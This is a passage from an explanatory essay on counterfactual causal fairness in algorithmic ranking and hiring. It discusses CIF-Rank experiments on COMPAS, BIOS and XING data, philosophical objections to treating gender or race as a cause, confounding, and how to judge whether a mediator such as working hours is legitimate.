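Yang and colleagues also applied the procedure to 4,162 defendants in the COMPAS data, all with at least one prior arrest. They ranked the defendants from lowest to highest risk score, as a court might when deciding whom to release or support first. The mediator is the number of prior arrests. Treating it as non-resolving assumes that arrests themselves reflect racial discrimination.

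Black men make up 59 per cent of these defendants but only 46 to 49 per cent of the top 500, 1,000 and 1,500 in the original ranking. White men make up 25 per cent of the defendants and 33 to 38 per cent of the top places. Both versions of CIF-Rank reverse this at the top of the list. When arrests are treated as a resolving mediator, White women appear among the first 500 but White men do not. When arrests are treated as non-resolving, all of the first 500 are Black, but by the top 1,000 every group's share is close to its share of the defendants.

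Removing the effect of race produces 500 places without a White person, probably because COMPAS scores are so coarse. They are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so hundreds of people tie. CIF-Rank shifts everyone in a group by the same amount, which moves large blocks of tied people past each other. Residuals from such coarse scores need not have the same distribution in every group, so the theorem that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity may not apply. An employer who grades candidates from 1 to 5 could see the same effect on a shortlist.

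The utility loss was 3 to 8 per cent with arrests treated as a resolving variable, and 3 to 10 per cent with arrests as non-resolving.

### Training a ranker on adjusted records

The procedure above adjusts the scores of the people being ranked. A company that uses learning to rank could instead adjust its past records, train a ranker on them, and use that ranker on new candidates. The company then has to decide whether to adjust the new candidates' records as well.

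In the hours model, suppose hours are non-resolving and Ana is among the past candidates. Her adjusted record has 42 hours, a skill of 22 and a score of 64. From many such records, a ranker learns to give one point per hour and one per unit of skill, with no deduction for women. If a woman just like Ana then applies and her record is left unadjusted at 34 hours, the ranker gives her 56 points, eight fewer than the fair score. Adjusting the training data has removed the direct effect of gender but not the effect mediated by hours. If hours are resolving, 56 is already the fair score and no further adjustment is needed.

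Yang and colleagues tested both options with ListNet, a standard ranking algorithm. They measured average precision, which is 100 per cent if the learned ranking lists the same people in the same order as the target ranking, and falls as the two lists diverge. The COMPAS figures come from the preprint.

| Mediator | Training records | New records | Moving company | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not applicable | original | original | 77% | 63% |
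| resolving | adjusted | original | 68% | 58% |
| resolving | adjusted | adjusted | 83% | 79% |
| non-resolving | adjusted | original | 27% | 50% |
| non-resolving | adjusted | adjusted | 91% | 74% |

Adjusting only the training records works badly for the moving company when lifting ability is non-resolving. This fits the example with Ana, because almost all of gender's effect there passes through the mediator. The drop is much smaller when lifting ability is resolving.

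The 91 per cent figure must measure agreement with the adjusted ranking, not the original one. Women held at most about 15 per cent of the top places in the original ranking and should hold about 37 per cent in the fair one, so the two lists could share no more than about 78 per cent of their members. The figure shows that a ranker can learn the fair order well, provided that somebody adjusts the new records first, but not that the fair ranker finds better workers than the original ranker.

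### The need for protected data

To adjust a new candidate's record, the employer has to know which group the candidate belongs to. European data protection law makes this difficult. Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2023) explain in *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment* that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of special categories of data, though gender and age are not among them. An employer might therefore have the data to credit Ana with eight hours for being a woman, but not to credit Dina with four for being Black. Whether discrimination law would allow either credit is a separate question.

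Whether working hours are treated as resolving also affects how much personal data the employer needs. If they are, a ranker trained on adjusted scores can in principle work without candidates' gender, but it needs that information if hours are non-resolving.

Checking for bias also requires protected data. In its toolkit, FINDHR, the European project behind the donated CVs, proposes secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations compute a joint result without showing one another their data. WIDE+'s *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) presents this as a way to audit software while protecting candidates' privacy. According to WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025), the Spanish job site InfoJobs has built two demonstrators with the toolkit, one a dashboard for monitoring discrimination and the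 other for testing fair-ranking methods.

As a compromise, Rus and colleagues propose adjusting the training records, which an employer can obtain lawfully or generate artificially, and then ranking real candidates without protected data. This option scored 27 per cent for the moving company with a non-resolving mediator, so its performance on recruitment data matters a great deal.

### One model or many

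Rus and colleagues tested CIF-Rank on BIOS, a collection of online biographies from 28 occupations. They scored each person by how closely the biography resembled the job title, measured with word2vec, a language-processing method known to absorb stereotypes. They inferred nationality from names and formed four groups: women and men with European names, and women and men with African, Asian or Latin American names. The reference group was women with African, Asian or Latin American names.

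They first fitted one causal model to all occupations together, then a separate model to each. The table gives women's share of the top ten places in each of six occupations, calculated from the published results for the four groups.

| Occupation | Original | One model for all | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 10% | 4% | 12% |
| Software engineer | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| Comedian | 8% | 6% | 20% |
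| Accountant | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Paralegal | 88% | 88% | 74% |
| Dietitian | 100% | 98% | 94% |

The single model failed because the direction of the bias varies by occupation. Men dominate the top of the list for surgeons, while women dominate it for dietitians. Across all occupations, European men had lower scores on average, since many of them scored poorly in occupations where women did well. The single model therefore gave European men extra points everywhere, including in surgery. The pooled figures did not reflect what happened within each field, as with the Berkeley admissions.

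Using a separate model for each occupation helped in most occupations, though not for accountants. A single model with occupation added to the graph gave similar results. A job-search site that estimates one correction across the whole site could therefore make its rankings less fair in particular occupations.

The researchers then trained a ranker called RankNet on the adjusted records and applied it to unadjusted ones. At least one under-represented group gained places in 11 of the 28 occupations. In some of the others, the already over-represented group gained places.

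### Small gains and a quota

In 2024, Rus, Yates and de Rijke published a larger comparison, *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*. They used BIOS again, this time with gender as the only protected attribute, and added profiles from the German career site XING for 44 occupations. The XING scores combine education, work experience and the number of profile views.

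Besides CIF-Rank, they tested two methods that transform candidates' records before ranking. LFR hides which group a person belongs to while preserving other useful information, and iFair is designed to keep candidates with similar qualifications close together. Neither method requires a new candidate's gender.

The fourth method was FA\*IR, which fills places from two queues, one for the protected group and one for everybody else. It normally takes the best remaining candidate from either queue, but takes the best protected candidate whenever the list would fall below a minimum. The minimum comes from a statistical test, which *FA\*IR* (2017) applies at every position. With a target share of one half and a significance level of 10 per cent, the first ten places must include at least three protected candidates, because ten tosses of a fair coin produce two or fewer heads about 5 per cent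 of the time and three or fewer about 17 per cent. Raising the target share to 90 per cent raises the minimum to eight.

| Method | Gender used for new candidates | Protected share of top ten, XING | Protected share of top ten, BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranker | no | 30% | 20% |
| CIF-Rank, training only | no | 32% | 22% |
| LFR | no | 32% | 26% |
| iFair | no | 30% | 27% |
| FA\*IR, target 50% | yes | 38% | 33% |
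| FA\*IR, target 90% | yes | 38% | 77% |

On average, CIF-Rank raised the protected group's share of the top ten by only two percentage points in each dataset. On BIOS, it improved the balance in 13 occupations but worsened it in eight. On XING, it improved the balance in 22 occupations, but in 17 it gave more places to the group that was already over-represented.

Rus and colleagues offer two explanations. Some adjustments moved candidates by so few places that the ranker could ignore them with little penalty. On XING, the direction of the bias also sometimes differed between the training and test records. Among lawyers, for example, CIF-Rank raised men's scores although men were already over-represented. Such errors are likely with so little data. XING supplied 40 profiles for each occupation and the researchers kept 40 per cent of them for testing, so each causal model was trained on only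 about 24 people. Employers face the same difficulty because a correction needs a separate estimate for each occupation, and few employers have many records for each one.

The comparison with FA\*IR is not entirely even, because FA\*IR used the gender of the people it ranked, while CIF-Rank used gender only in training. Adjusting the test records too, as Yang and colleagues did in their more successful runs, would have made the comparison fairer. FA\*IR is also designed to control the share of protected candidates directly, which is what the table measures. CIF-Rank is designed to remove particular effects of gender, so a small change in the share is not a failure if those effects are small.

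With a target of 90 per cent, FA\*IR turned under-representation into over-representation on BIOS but made no difference on XING, perhaps because the test pools of about 16 people contained too few protected candidates. FA\*IR also enforces its minimum whatever the reason for a gap, so an employer who accepts working hours as a criterion cannot exempt differences due to hours. CIF-Rank allows this exemption. It also gives everyone in a group the same correction, which makes a score easier to explain to a candidate.

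Later results on COMPAS were similarly modest. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained RankNet on records adjusted with CIF-Rank in *FairDiverse*, a collection of fair-ranking software that Rus helped to develop. Black women's share of the top 100 rose from 10 to 13 per cent, but their share of the top 300 fell from 11 to 10 per cent.

Even a large gain in the ranking may not lead to more interviews. In an experiment with online participants, Fabris and colleagues found that giving European and non-European candidates equally visible places did not necessarily lead to a balanced shortlist. The design of the task and the details in each profile also affected whom participants picked.

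## What the counterfactual assumes

In the hours model, Ana scores 53 points as a woman and would score 64 as a man. The second number comes entirely from the model's equations, because nobody can observe Ana as a man. Yang and colleagues' guarantee of a fair ranking therefore depends on those equations. An employer who relies on such a ranking assumes that gender can have effects, that no hidden factor influences both hours and score, that the paths can be separated, and that the graph and the records are accurate.

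### Whether gender can be a cause

An analyst calculates Ana's score as a man by changing one variable and letting the consequences follow. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this step in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for identification. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the idea of the same person with only their race changed makes no sense, because race shapes people's medical care, schooling and neighbourhood from birth. It is like asking what effect being Germany rather than Uruguay has on a country, apart from its history, institutions and language. This objection is conceptual, whereas the usual objection to treating race as a cause is the practical one that nobody can change a person's race.

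Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to sex. They focus on modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism, which can change while the others stay the same. They draw an analogy with religion, in which going to Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is rather than an effect of it. One Catholic can stop going, but if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations constitutive. In the Berkeley case, they regard the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments as part of what sex means in society.

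They also argue that these patterns explain why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. Rejecting applicants with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not add to a wider disadvantage, because earlobes do not affect which careers people encourage a child to pursue. A graph that shows such patterns as effects of sex separates sex from what makes sex discrimination objectionable.

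If part of being a woman is being expected to care for others and work shorter hours, the arrow from gender to hours connects gender to a part of itself. Ana's 11 missing points then no longer divide clearly into three direct and eight mediated. Kopp's Swiss study somewhat supports the doubt about modularity. Recruiters there penalised men more than women for wanting part-time work, especially in traditional regions. If men and women worked the same hours, the difference in penalties might well shrink, so changing one arrow would change another.

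This objection applies more strongly to imagining different hours for all women than to imagining one applicant as a man, because changing one applicant would leave the social meaning of part-time work intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individual changes are easy to imagine, but reply that researchers study individuals to learn about general relations. An auditor, however, may care about Ana for her own sake.

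The objection also applies to path-specific methods. As an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out, these methods still change the race variable at the top of the causal graph before sorting its effects into fair and unfair ones.

### Which change to imagine

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what an analyst changes when switching someone's race in a counterfactual. They distinguish three views of race: that it is biological, that it does not exist, and that societies created it. Treating race as a variable that can be switched while the person stays the same fits the biological view best, which they consider scientifically outdated. They expect similar arguments to apply to gender.

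Kasirzadeh and Smart's other objection is that counterfactuals are vague. Whether a university would have admitted a Latina applicant called Nora if she had not been Latina depends on which imagined world we consider most similar to ours. Pearl answers that people share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people's models vary with their position in society. They list ten questions for designers to answer, including which view of race they have adopted and whether that view could do harm.

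In part of their criticism, they assume that counterfactual fairness keeps everything about a person fixed except the protected attribute. That describes a label swap better than Kusner and colleagues' definition, under which Ana's hours can change. But they also ask how anyone knows which features depend on the attribute, which is also a problem for the definition.

Much of the vagueness concerns timing. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi, 2022) recommends stating when the change occurs and how the decision-maker learns of the attribute. For Ana, the timing determines whether her hours count as a mediator.

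| When Ana begins to count as a man | What changes | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| When the program scores her | The three-point deduction | 56 |
| Before she settles on her hours | The deduction and her hours | 64 |
| At birth | Possibly her schooling and skill as well | 64 only if her skill stays the same |

### Three replies and their costs

The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed changing only the decision-maker's perception of a person, as experiments with fictitious résumés do. In one American study, résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Changing only perception avoids imagining a different life for Ana, but it treats everything before the application as given, including her 34 hours. Like the label swap, it therefore captures only the three-point deduction.

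Even perceptions may be hard to isolate. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. The movements are always identical, but people see a witch casting a spell when the woman wears a pointy hat and a woman talking to herself when she doesn't. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite psychological research in which people more readily saw a push as violent when a Black person did it. A researcher therefore has to decide which beliefs belong to the perception of race and which to hold constant, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this choice often conceals a moral judgement.

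Kopp's recruiters may similarly have seen a man's request for part-time work as a different kind of request from a woman's. This is less of a problem for a formula with a gender column, because anyone can change the entry and recalculate the score.

Another reply accepts that gender is made up of other things and treats it as a simplified summary of them. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, we can say it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red, and both explanations are true at different levels of detail. The paper treats race as a high-level variable like red, and the features that constitute it as low-level variables like crimson. Nobody can change race without changing some of these features, but that is no more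 of a problem than being unable to change whether an object is red without changing its shade.

The summary works only if the features it combines have the same effect, as all shades of red do on the bird. In an approximate version, nearly every feature's effect must be close to the average effect. The hours model would fail this test if "gender" included both the label on the application and a person's usual hours, because the label changes the score by three points and the hours change it by eight. The analyst could leave hours out of gender and keep them as a mediator, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute this separation. Mossé and colleagues accept that such choices require moral judgement. They think their method's advantage is that it makes the choices explicit, so that others can challenge them.

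The remaining option is to keep gender fixed and change only its effects, as Didden did for groups in the German pay study. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023) adapts this idea to individuals by matching ranks. A woman who works more hours than 70 per cent of comparable women is assigned the hours of a man who works more than 70 per cent of comparable men. If men's and women's hours are equally spread out, Ana moves from 34 to 42 hours, the same result as before. If men's hours vary half as much as women's, she moves to 41.

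This method gives up the claim about Ana herself. The 42 hours are those of a man whose position among men matches hers among women, and she might have worked a different number. The paper describes its aim as "quasi-individual" fairness because nobody can identify the true effect on one person. Kohler-Hausmann also objects to resetting mediators, because researchers cannot assume that today's relationships would continue. For example, in a society where Black and white families had the same incomes, race might no longer have the same effect on health.

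### Hidden causes of both hours and score

Suppose that health explains all the differences in hours among women and among men. In the equation H = 40 − 8 × G + U, U is then a measure of health. Good health might also help candidates keep an unbroken work record, for which the program gives half a point per unit of U:

- S = H + Q − 3 × G + 0.5 × U

An analyst without health records compares women and men who work the same hours. A woman who can work 36 hours is four hours above the average for women, while a man who can work 36 is four below the average for men. She is therefore eight units healthier than he is, which gives her four extra points. These outweigh the three-point deduction, so the analyst concludes that the program favours women.

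| | Direct effect | Mediated effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −3 | −8 | −11 |
| Estimated without health | +1 | −12 | −11 |

The total is correct because gender does not affect health in this example. A ranking that treats hours as non-resolving would still be fair, since it gives every woman 11 points. But if hours are resolving, the software takes a point away from every woman when it should give her three. Accepting hours as a legitimate criterion makes the ranking more vulnerable to hidden confounders of hours and score.

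Parenthood can be either a confounder or a mediator. If the men and women in a pool are equally likely to have children, and having a child reduces their hours and interrupts their careers, it is a confounder like health. (A child may reduce a mother's hours more than a father's, in which case the equation for hours needs an interaction.) Being a child's main carer is different, because gender affects who takes on that role. It is a mediator, on this path:

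- gender → main carer → working hours → score

An analyst who mistakes caring duties for a confounder would compare only women and men with the same caring duties. If caring accounts for six hours of the eight-hour gap in working hours between women and men, this comparison finds a gap of only two hours, and the software assigns Ana 36 hours instead of 42.

If caring also affects the score through a career break, it is both a mediator and a common cause of hours and score. Leaving it out distorts the estimated effect of hours, while holding it constant removes part of gender's effect. The analyst can still treat caring and hours together as one mediator, but an employer who accepts hours and not career breaks as grounds for a lower score needs separate estimates.

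The best remedy for confounding is to record the missing factor, but employers often may not or should not ask about health. When the factor can't be recorded, an analyst can calculate how much it would change the result. If good health adds c points per unit of U, the true direct effect in the example equals the estimate minus 8 × c. An analyst who estimates +1 and believes that c is at most 0.5 can conclude only that the true effect lies between −3 and +1. The apparent advantage for women disappears once c reaches 0.125. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding*, derive bounds for measures of causal fairness under different sources of confounding. The reliability of such bounds depends on how well the analyst judges the possible strength of the hidden factor.

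Another approach is to replace the assumption. Morelli, Faleh and Brandt (2025), in *RAPSEM*, study mediators that cannot be measured directly. Standard models for such mediators assume that researchers have included every relevant confounder. They note that this is often untrue and propose a model that instead assumes rank preservation, which means roughly that a change in the cause leaves people in the same order. An employer would have to decide whether this assumption is any more believable.

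### Hours, experience and inseparable paths

Employers may accept one use of working hours and reject another. Suppose that a program gives four points to anyone who is available full-time or has recent experience, and that only full-time work provides such experience. As in the example with eight candidates, three in four men and one in four women work full-time. Men therefore score 3 points on average and women 1. The employer accepts availability as a criterion but considers the experience requirement unfair, so it objects to this path:

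- gender → working hours → experience → score

To remove the effect of this path, the analyst keeps each woman's hours the same but gives her the experience she would have as a man. This requires knowing her hours both as a woman and as a man, and the result depends on how the two are related.

| Assumption about women who work full-time | Women who get four points | Women's average score |
|---|---|---|
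| All would also work full-time as men | 12 in 16 | 3 |
| Their hours as men are unrelated to their hours as women | 13 in 16 | 3.25 |
| All would work part-time as men | 16 in 16 | 4 |

All three assumptions fit the same data, and an experiment could not decide between them. An employer could assign hours at random to learn how they affect experience and scores, but could never observe the hours a particular woman would have worked had she been a man. This is why the path fails Avin, Shpitser and Pearl's graphical test.

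Women's average score depends on which assumption is used because the program treats hours and experience as substitutes. If it gave two points for each separately, women would average 0.5 points for hours and 1.5 for experience, a total of 2, under all three assumptions. An additive formula makes the paths much easier to separate, but any one woman's fair score still depends on the hours she would have worked as a man, which are unknown.

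Employers can also avoid the problem by counting experience in calendar years instead of full-time equivalents, which removes much of the effect of hours on measured experience. Or they can treat hours and experience as a single mediator, but then they must accept or reject both.

*Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mediators separate by adjusting them in the order of the graph. For example, a woman who can work 34 hours might have more recent experience than 80 per cent of women with those hours. The method would first move her to the corresponding number of hours among men, say 42, and then give her more experience than 80 per cent of men who work 42 hours. Adjusting hours and experience independently could produce unlikely combinations of the two. The method does not need to assume how a person's hours as a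 woman relate to the same person's hours as a man. As with the rank-matching method, the result describes a comparable man and not necessarily what she would have done.

### When the graph is uncertain

Statistical tests can often show that two variables are connected without showing which affects the other. Zuo and colleagues therefore sort variables into three groups: those that the protected attribute, here gender, affects in every causal graph that fits the data, those it affects in only some, and those it affects in none. A cautious designer would use only the last group, but this can leave little to rank people by.

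If nothing in the graph affects gender and there are no hidden confounders, gender must directly or indirectly affect every variable associated with it, so the designer only has to look for associations to find the variables it affects.

This shortcut can fail in an applicant pool. Zuo and colleagues also assume no selection bias, but people choose whether to apply. In the earlier pool where the men were older, gender had no effect on age. A designer who relied on associations would conclude that gender affected age, and would exclude age from the score without good reason.

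Learning a graph also becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows, because each test can go wrong. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, reduces the number of tests by grouping variables. One example concerns hiring for physically demanding jobs, with seven variables: gender, nationality, two physical tests, two medical tests and education. Grouping them into four clusters reduces the number of pairs from 21 to 6. The physical tests are "admissible", which corresponds roughly to a resolving mediator. The prediction should then satisfy this condition:

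- P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X = x))

This means that if everyone had the same physical test results, each prediction would be equally likely for every gender and nationality. X stands for the physical tests, and "do" marks an intervention.

Several graphs may still fit the data, and each may require the software to adjust for different variables. Chikahara's method calculates the unfairness under each possible adjustment and penalises the largest value during training. In experiments on artificial and real data, it balanced fairness and accuracy better than existing methods. But the condition applies to groups, not to a particular person such as Ana, and the method still assumes there are no hidden confounders.

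### Ranges instead of single numbers

If several causal models fit the data, an analyst can report the range of answers those models give, which is called partial identification. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* applies this method in four steps.

1. A search algorithm lists the causal graphs that fit the data.
2. The analyst removes those that contradict background knowledge, such as a graph in which the score affects a person's age.
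3. For each remaining graph, the software generates many complete causal models that fit the data and calculates the unfairness in each.
4. It combines the results and reports their average and an interval, such as the middle 95 per cent.

The method does not require linear equations, but it works only with categories, so an employer would have to divide hours into bands. An analysis of the COMPAS risk scores using this method attributed part of African-American defendants' higher scores to spurious effects from confounders such as birthplace. It also showed a direct effect of age, which lowered older people's scores.

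For individuals, the range can sometimes shrink to two values. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a single unobserved term always raises a mediator or always lowers it. The data then leave two possibilities. Either people keep their rank when their gender changes, or the ranks reverse, so that the woman with the longest hours would work the shortest hours as a man. Ana works two hours more than the average for women. If hours are spread symmetrically and equally widely in both groups, she would work 42 or 38 hours as a man, and score 64 or 60. Both scores beat Carl's 57, so her place is the same under either possibility. Ma and colleagues train several neural networks to generate counterfactual mediators, then penalise the prediction for the most unfair result.

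*Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) observes that earlier methods for individual counterfactuals require either a known structural causal model or a similar condition.

Ranges also help show how many people a path harms, which averages can hide. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size. In one, the direct effect makes everyone worse off and the mediated effect makes up for it. In the other, the reverse happens. Nobody ends up worse off, yet each path harms half of the people.

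Even a randomised trial cannot reveal the exact share harmed, because it shows each person's result under only one condition. Suppose that 50 per cent of women would reach a shortlist if the program scored them as men, and 40 per cent if it scored them as women, with the same hours either way. The direct effect could remove 10 per cent of women from the shortlist and add none, or it could remove 50 per cent and add another 40 per cent. Yan and colleagues derive the tightest possible bounds for such shares and show that information about people's other characteristics can narrow them.

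### Missing and badly measured mediators

A poorly measured mediator makes the direct effect look larger or smaller than it is. Jobseekers on the Swiss site, for example, did not always search for the hours they had told the employment service they wanted. Suppose that in the original hours model, half of the variation in recorded hours within each sex is random error. The software would then estimate that an hour is worth half a point instead of one, so it would attribute only four of the 11 points to hours and seven to direct treatment. An employer who accepted hours as a resolving mediator would give every woman seven points back, four too many.

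An employer with no record of hours can still close the gap by adjusting women's scores. *Rank-Preserving Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Mediators* (Boustani and Bothmann, 2026) shows that adjusting scores in this way, without observing the mediator, can remove the difference between groups but still rank individuals wrongly.

In a variation on the hours model, the program scores candidates as before. Ines would work far longer hours if she were a man, but Jana would work the same hours. Two male candidates have the hours and skill that Ines and Jana would have as men, so the men average 62 points and the women 51. The employer sees only gender and scores, and adds 11 points to each woman's score.

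| | Hours | Hours as a man | Skill | Program's score | Score plus 11 | Score as a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20 | 36 | 33 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| Jana | 40 | 40 | 15 | 52 | 63 | 55 |
| Average | 30 | 38 | 24 | 51 | 62 | 62 |

The women now average 62 points, the same as the men, so an audit of group averages would find nothing wrong. But Jana still ranks above Ines, even though Ines would score 14 points more than Jana if they were both men.

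Boustani and Bothmann propose estimating the hidden mediator from proxies. An employer without records of working hours might use parental leave dates or gaps between jobs. Their model, Causal Mediator Flows, uses a neural network to infer the mediator from these proxies, then adjusts the mediator and the outcome one arrow at a time. In preliminary simulations and a study of law school rankings, it reconstructed the fair ranking of individuals better than methods that bypassed the mediator. It also estimates its own uncertainty, which matters because weak proxies could leave Ines and Jana in the wrong order.

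## Criteria for a legitimate mediator

To compute a counterfactually fair ranking, someone must first decide whether to keep candidates' actual working hours or recalculate them for the counterfactual. For Ana, who can work 34 hours and would work 42 as a man, this decision changes her score by eight points. Researchers have several labels for recording such a decision, but none of them justifies it.

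### What the labels presuppose

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "resolving" for any variable that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". In the paper's terms, a score exhibits unresolved discrimination if some path leads from the protected attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

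Their second label, "proxy", is for a variable that the protected attribute affects and that should not influence the decision, such as a name or the language somebody speaks at home. A score R is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to a different value would leave the distribution of scores unchanged:

- P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

A sceptic treats every path from gender to the score as a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. An analyst with what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every path that doesn't contain a proxy. Zhu and colleagues start from the sceptical view of mediators, while Wu and colleagues start from the benevolent one. The survey *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) describes the benevolent approach as easier to manage because the analyst only has to examine paths that contain a proxy.

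Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders discuss explanatory attributes without using causal graphs in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013). An attribute can therefore be explanatory even if it is only correlated with gender, like age in the earlier pool where the men were older. Chikahara defines admissible features as those whose use does not count as indirect discrimination, which comes close to assuming what a court would have to decide.

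Plečko and Bareinboim borrow the term "business necessity" from US law, which sometimes lets an employer use a criterion that disadvantages a group if the criterion is relevant to the business. They apply the term to types of path (direct, mediated or spurious) instead of to variables. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* describes the choices as a spectrum. At one end, business necessity covers no path and the groups must have equal outcomes. At the other end, it covers every path and a score only has to predict the outcome equally well for each group.

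| Label | Applies to | What the analyst has already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving variable | a variable | The protected attribute's influence on it is acceptable |
| Proxy | a variable | It should not influence the decision |
| Explanatory attribute | a variable | Group differences in it justify different outcomes |
| Admissible feature | a variable | Using it is not indirect discrimination |
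| Business necessity | a type of path | The business has a good enough reason to use it |

Labelling a variable can approve more than the analyst intended. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, one resolving variable is enough to clear a whole path, and Binkyte and colleagues have the same rule for what they call explaining variables. Suppose that an employer trains men more than women and then ranks its staff by skill:

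- gender → training → skill → score

If skill is a resolving variable, the analysis finds no unresolved discrimination on this path, although the employer caused the difference in skill.

More data would not remove the need for judgement. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after somebody has chosen the resolving variables, one cannot in general tell from the joint distribution of the data whether the most accurate score exhibits unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two causal models that generate identical data. In one, the protected attribute affects the score only through a resolving variable, while in the other, the same scores come from the protected attribute itself combined with another feature. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which includes a version of their paper, describes "deliberate judgment calls" about causal influences as central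 to the proposal.

### Choice of department at Berkeley

The standard example of a disputed mediator is the choice of department in Berkeley's graduate admissions. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, the university admitted 44.2 per cent of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6 per cent of 4,321 female applicants across all 101 departments in autumn 1973. Most later analyses use only the six largest departments.

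| Department | Applicants | Share who were women | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |

Together, these departments admitted about 45 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) recalculates the rates as if both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions. This lowers the men's rate to 39 per cent and raises the women's to 43 per cent. Almost all of the women's advantage comes from department A, which received only 108 applications from women. Without that department, both adjusted rates are about 33 per cent.

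These figures contain no sign of discrimination against women if choice of department is resolving, but they show a disadvantage of about 15 points if it is non-resolving. *Fair Enough?* points out that the causal structure does not determine which view is right. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell, who first analysed the data, blamed wider social biases and cleared the admissions committees. But women might also have avoided some departments because those departments treated women badly, in which case their choices would partly reflect the university's own conduct.

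Researchers who accept a mediator as legitimate still need to establish the direct effect. The statistician William Kruskal objected to comparing men's and women's admission rates within departments, because a hidden factor such as an applicant's home state could affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. Similarly, if the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates would be a sign of unequal treatment.

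*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for such hidden factors and concludes that the data cannot settle whether the decisions were fair. It includes a formula for the range of direct effects that fit the data. For department A, this range runs from 84 percentage points against women to 80 points in their favour. Only information about the applicants themselves could narrow the range much.

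### Four reasons and a survey

People who defend a mediator usually argue that the job needs it, that the person chose it, that discrimination did not produce it, or that the employer could not cheaply accommodate a different value. A survey suggests that the public thinks along similar lines. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Nina Grgić-Hlača, Elissa Redmiles and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people which facts about a defendant software may fairly use to predict reoffending. They explained the answers using eight properties of each fact, including its relevance, whether the person has control over it, whether using it creates a vicious circle, and whether membership of a protected group causes it.

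A person's ratings of the eight properties predicted with more than 85 per cent accuracy whether that person would call the use of a fact fair. But people disagreed considerably with one another, so the survey is better for explaining their judgments than for deciding which uses are fair. It also concerned criminal justice rather than hiring. None of the eight properties covers the cost of accommodation, which depends on the employer rather than the fact.

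The protected attribute affects every mediator by definition, so this influence can't distinguish legitimate mediators from illegitimate ones. Anyone who objects to a fact merely because group membership influences it will reject working hours, skill and education.

### Whether the job needs it

Employers hire people to get work done, and someone who cannot do the work may gain little from being hired. If a ranking credits Ana with 42 hours, she is still eight hours short, and any colleagues or customers who depend on those hours are harmed by a decision they had no part in. The job's need for the hours is also easier to check than the other criteria, because an employer can describe the tasks and a critic can challenge the description.

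The main weakness of this criterion, which the philosopher Bernard Williams described in *The Idea of Equality* (1962), is that a requirement can be relevant to the job while the opportunity to meet it remains very unequal. In his example, a society recruits its warriors only from rich families. Reformers replace this rule with a fair contest of strength, which warriors need, but the rich families still win nearly all the places because everybody else is undernourished.

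The employer also defines the job. The Italian interviews suggested that a vacancy may be full-time because of the budget. The advertised hours therefore show what the employer asked for, but showing that the work requires them takes further evidence.

### Whether the person chose it

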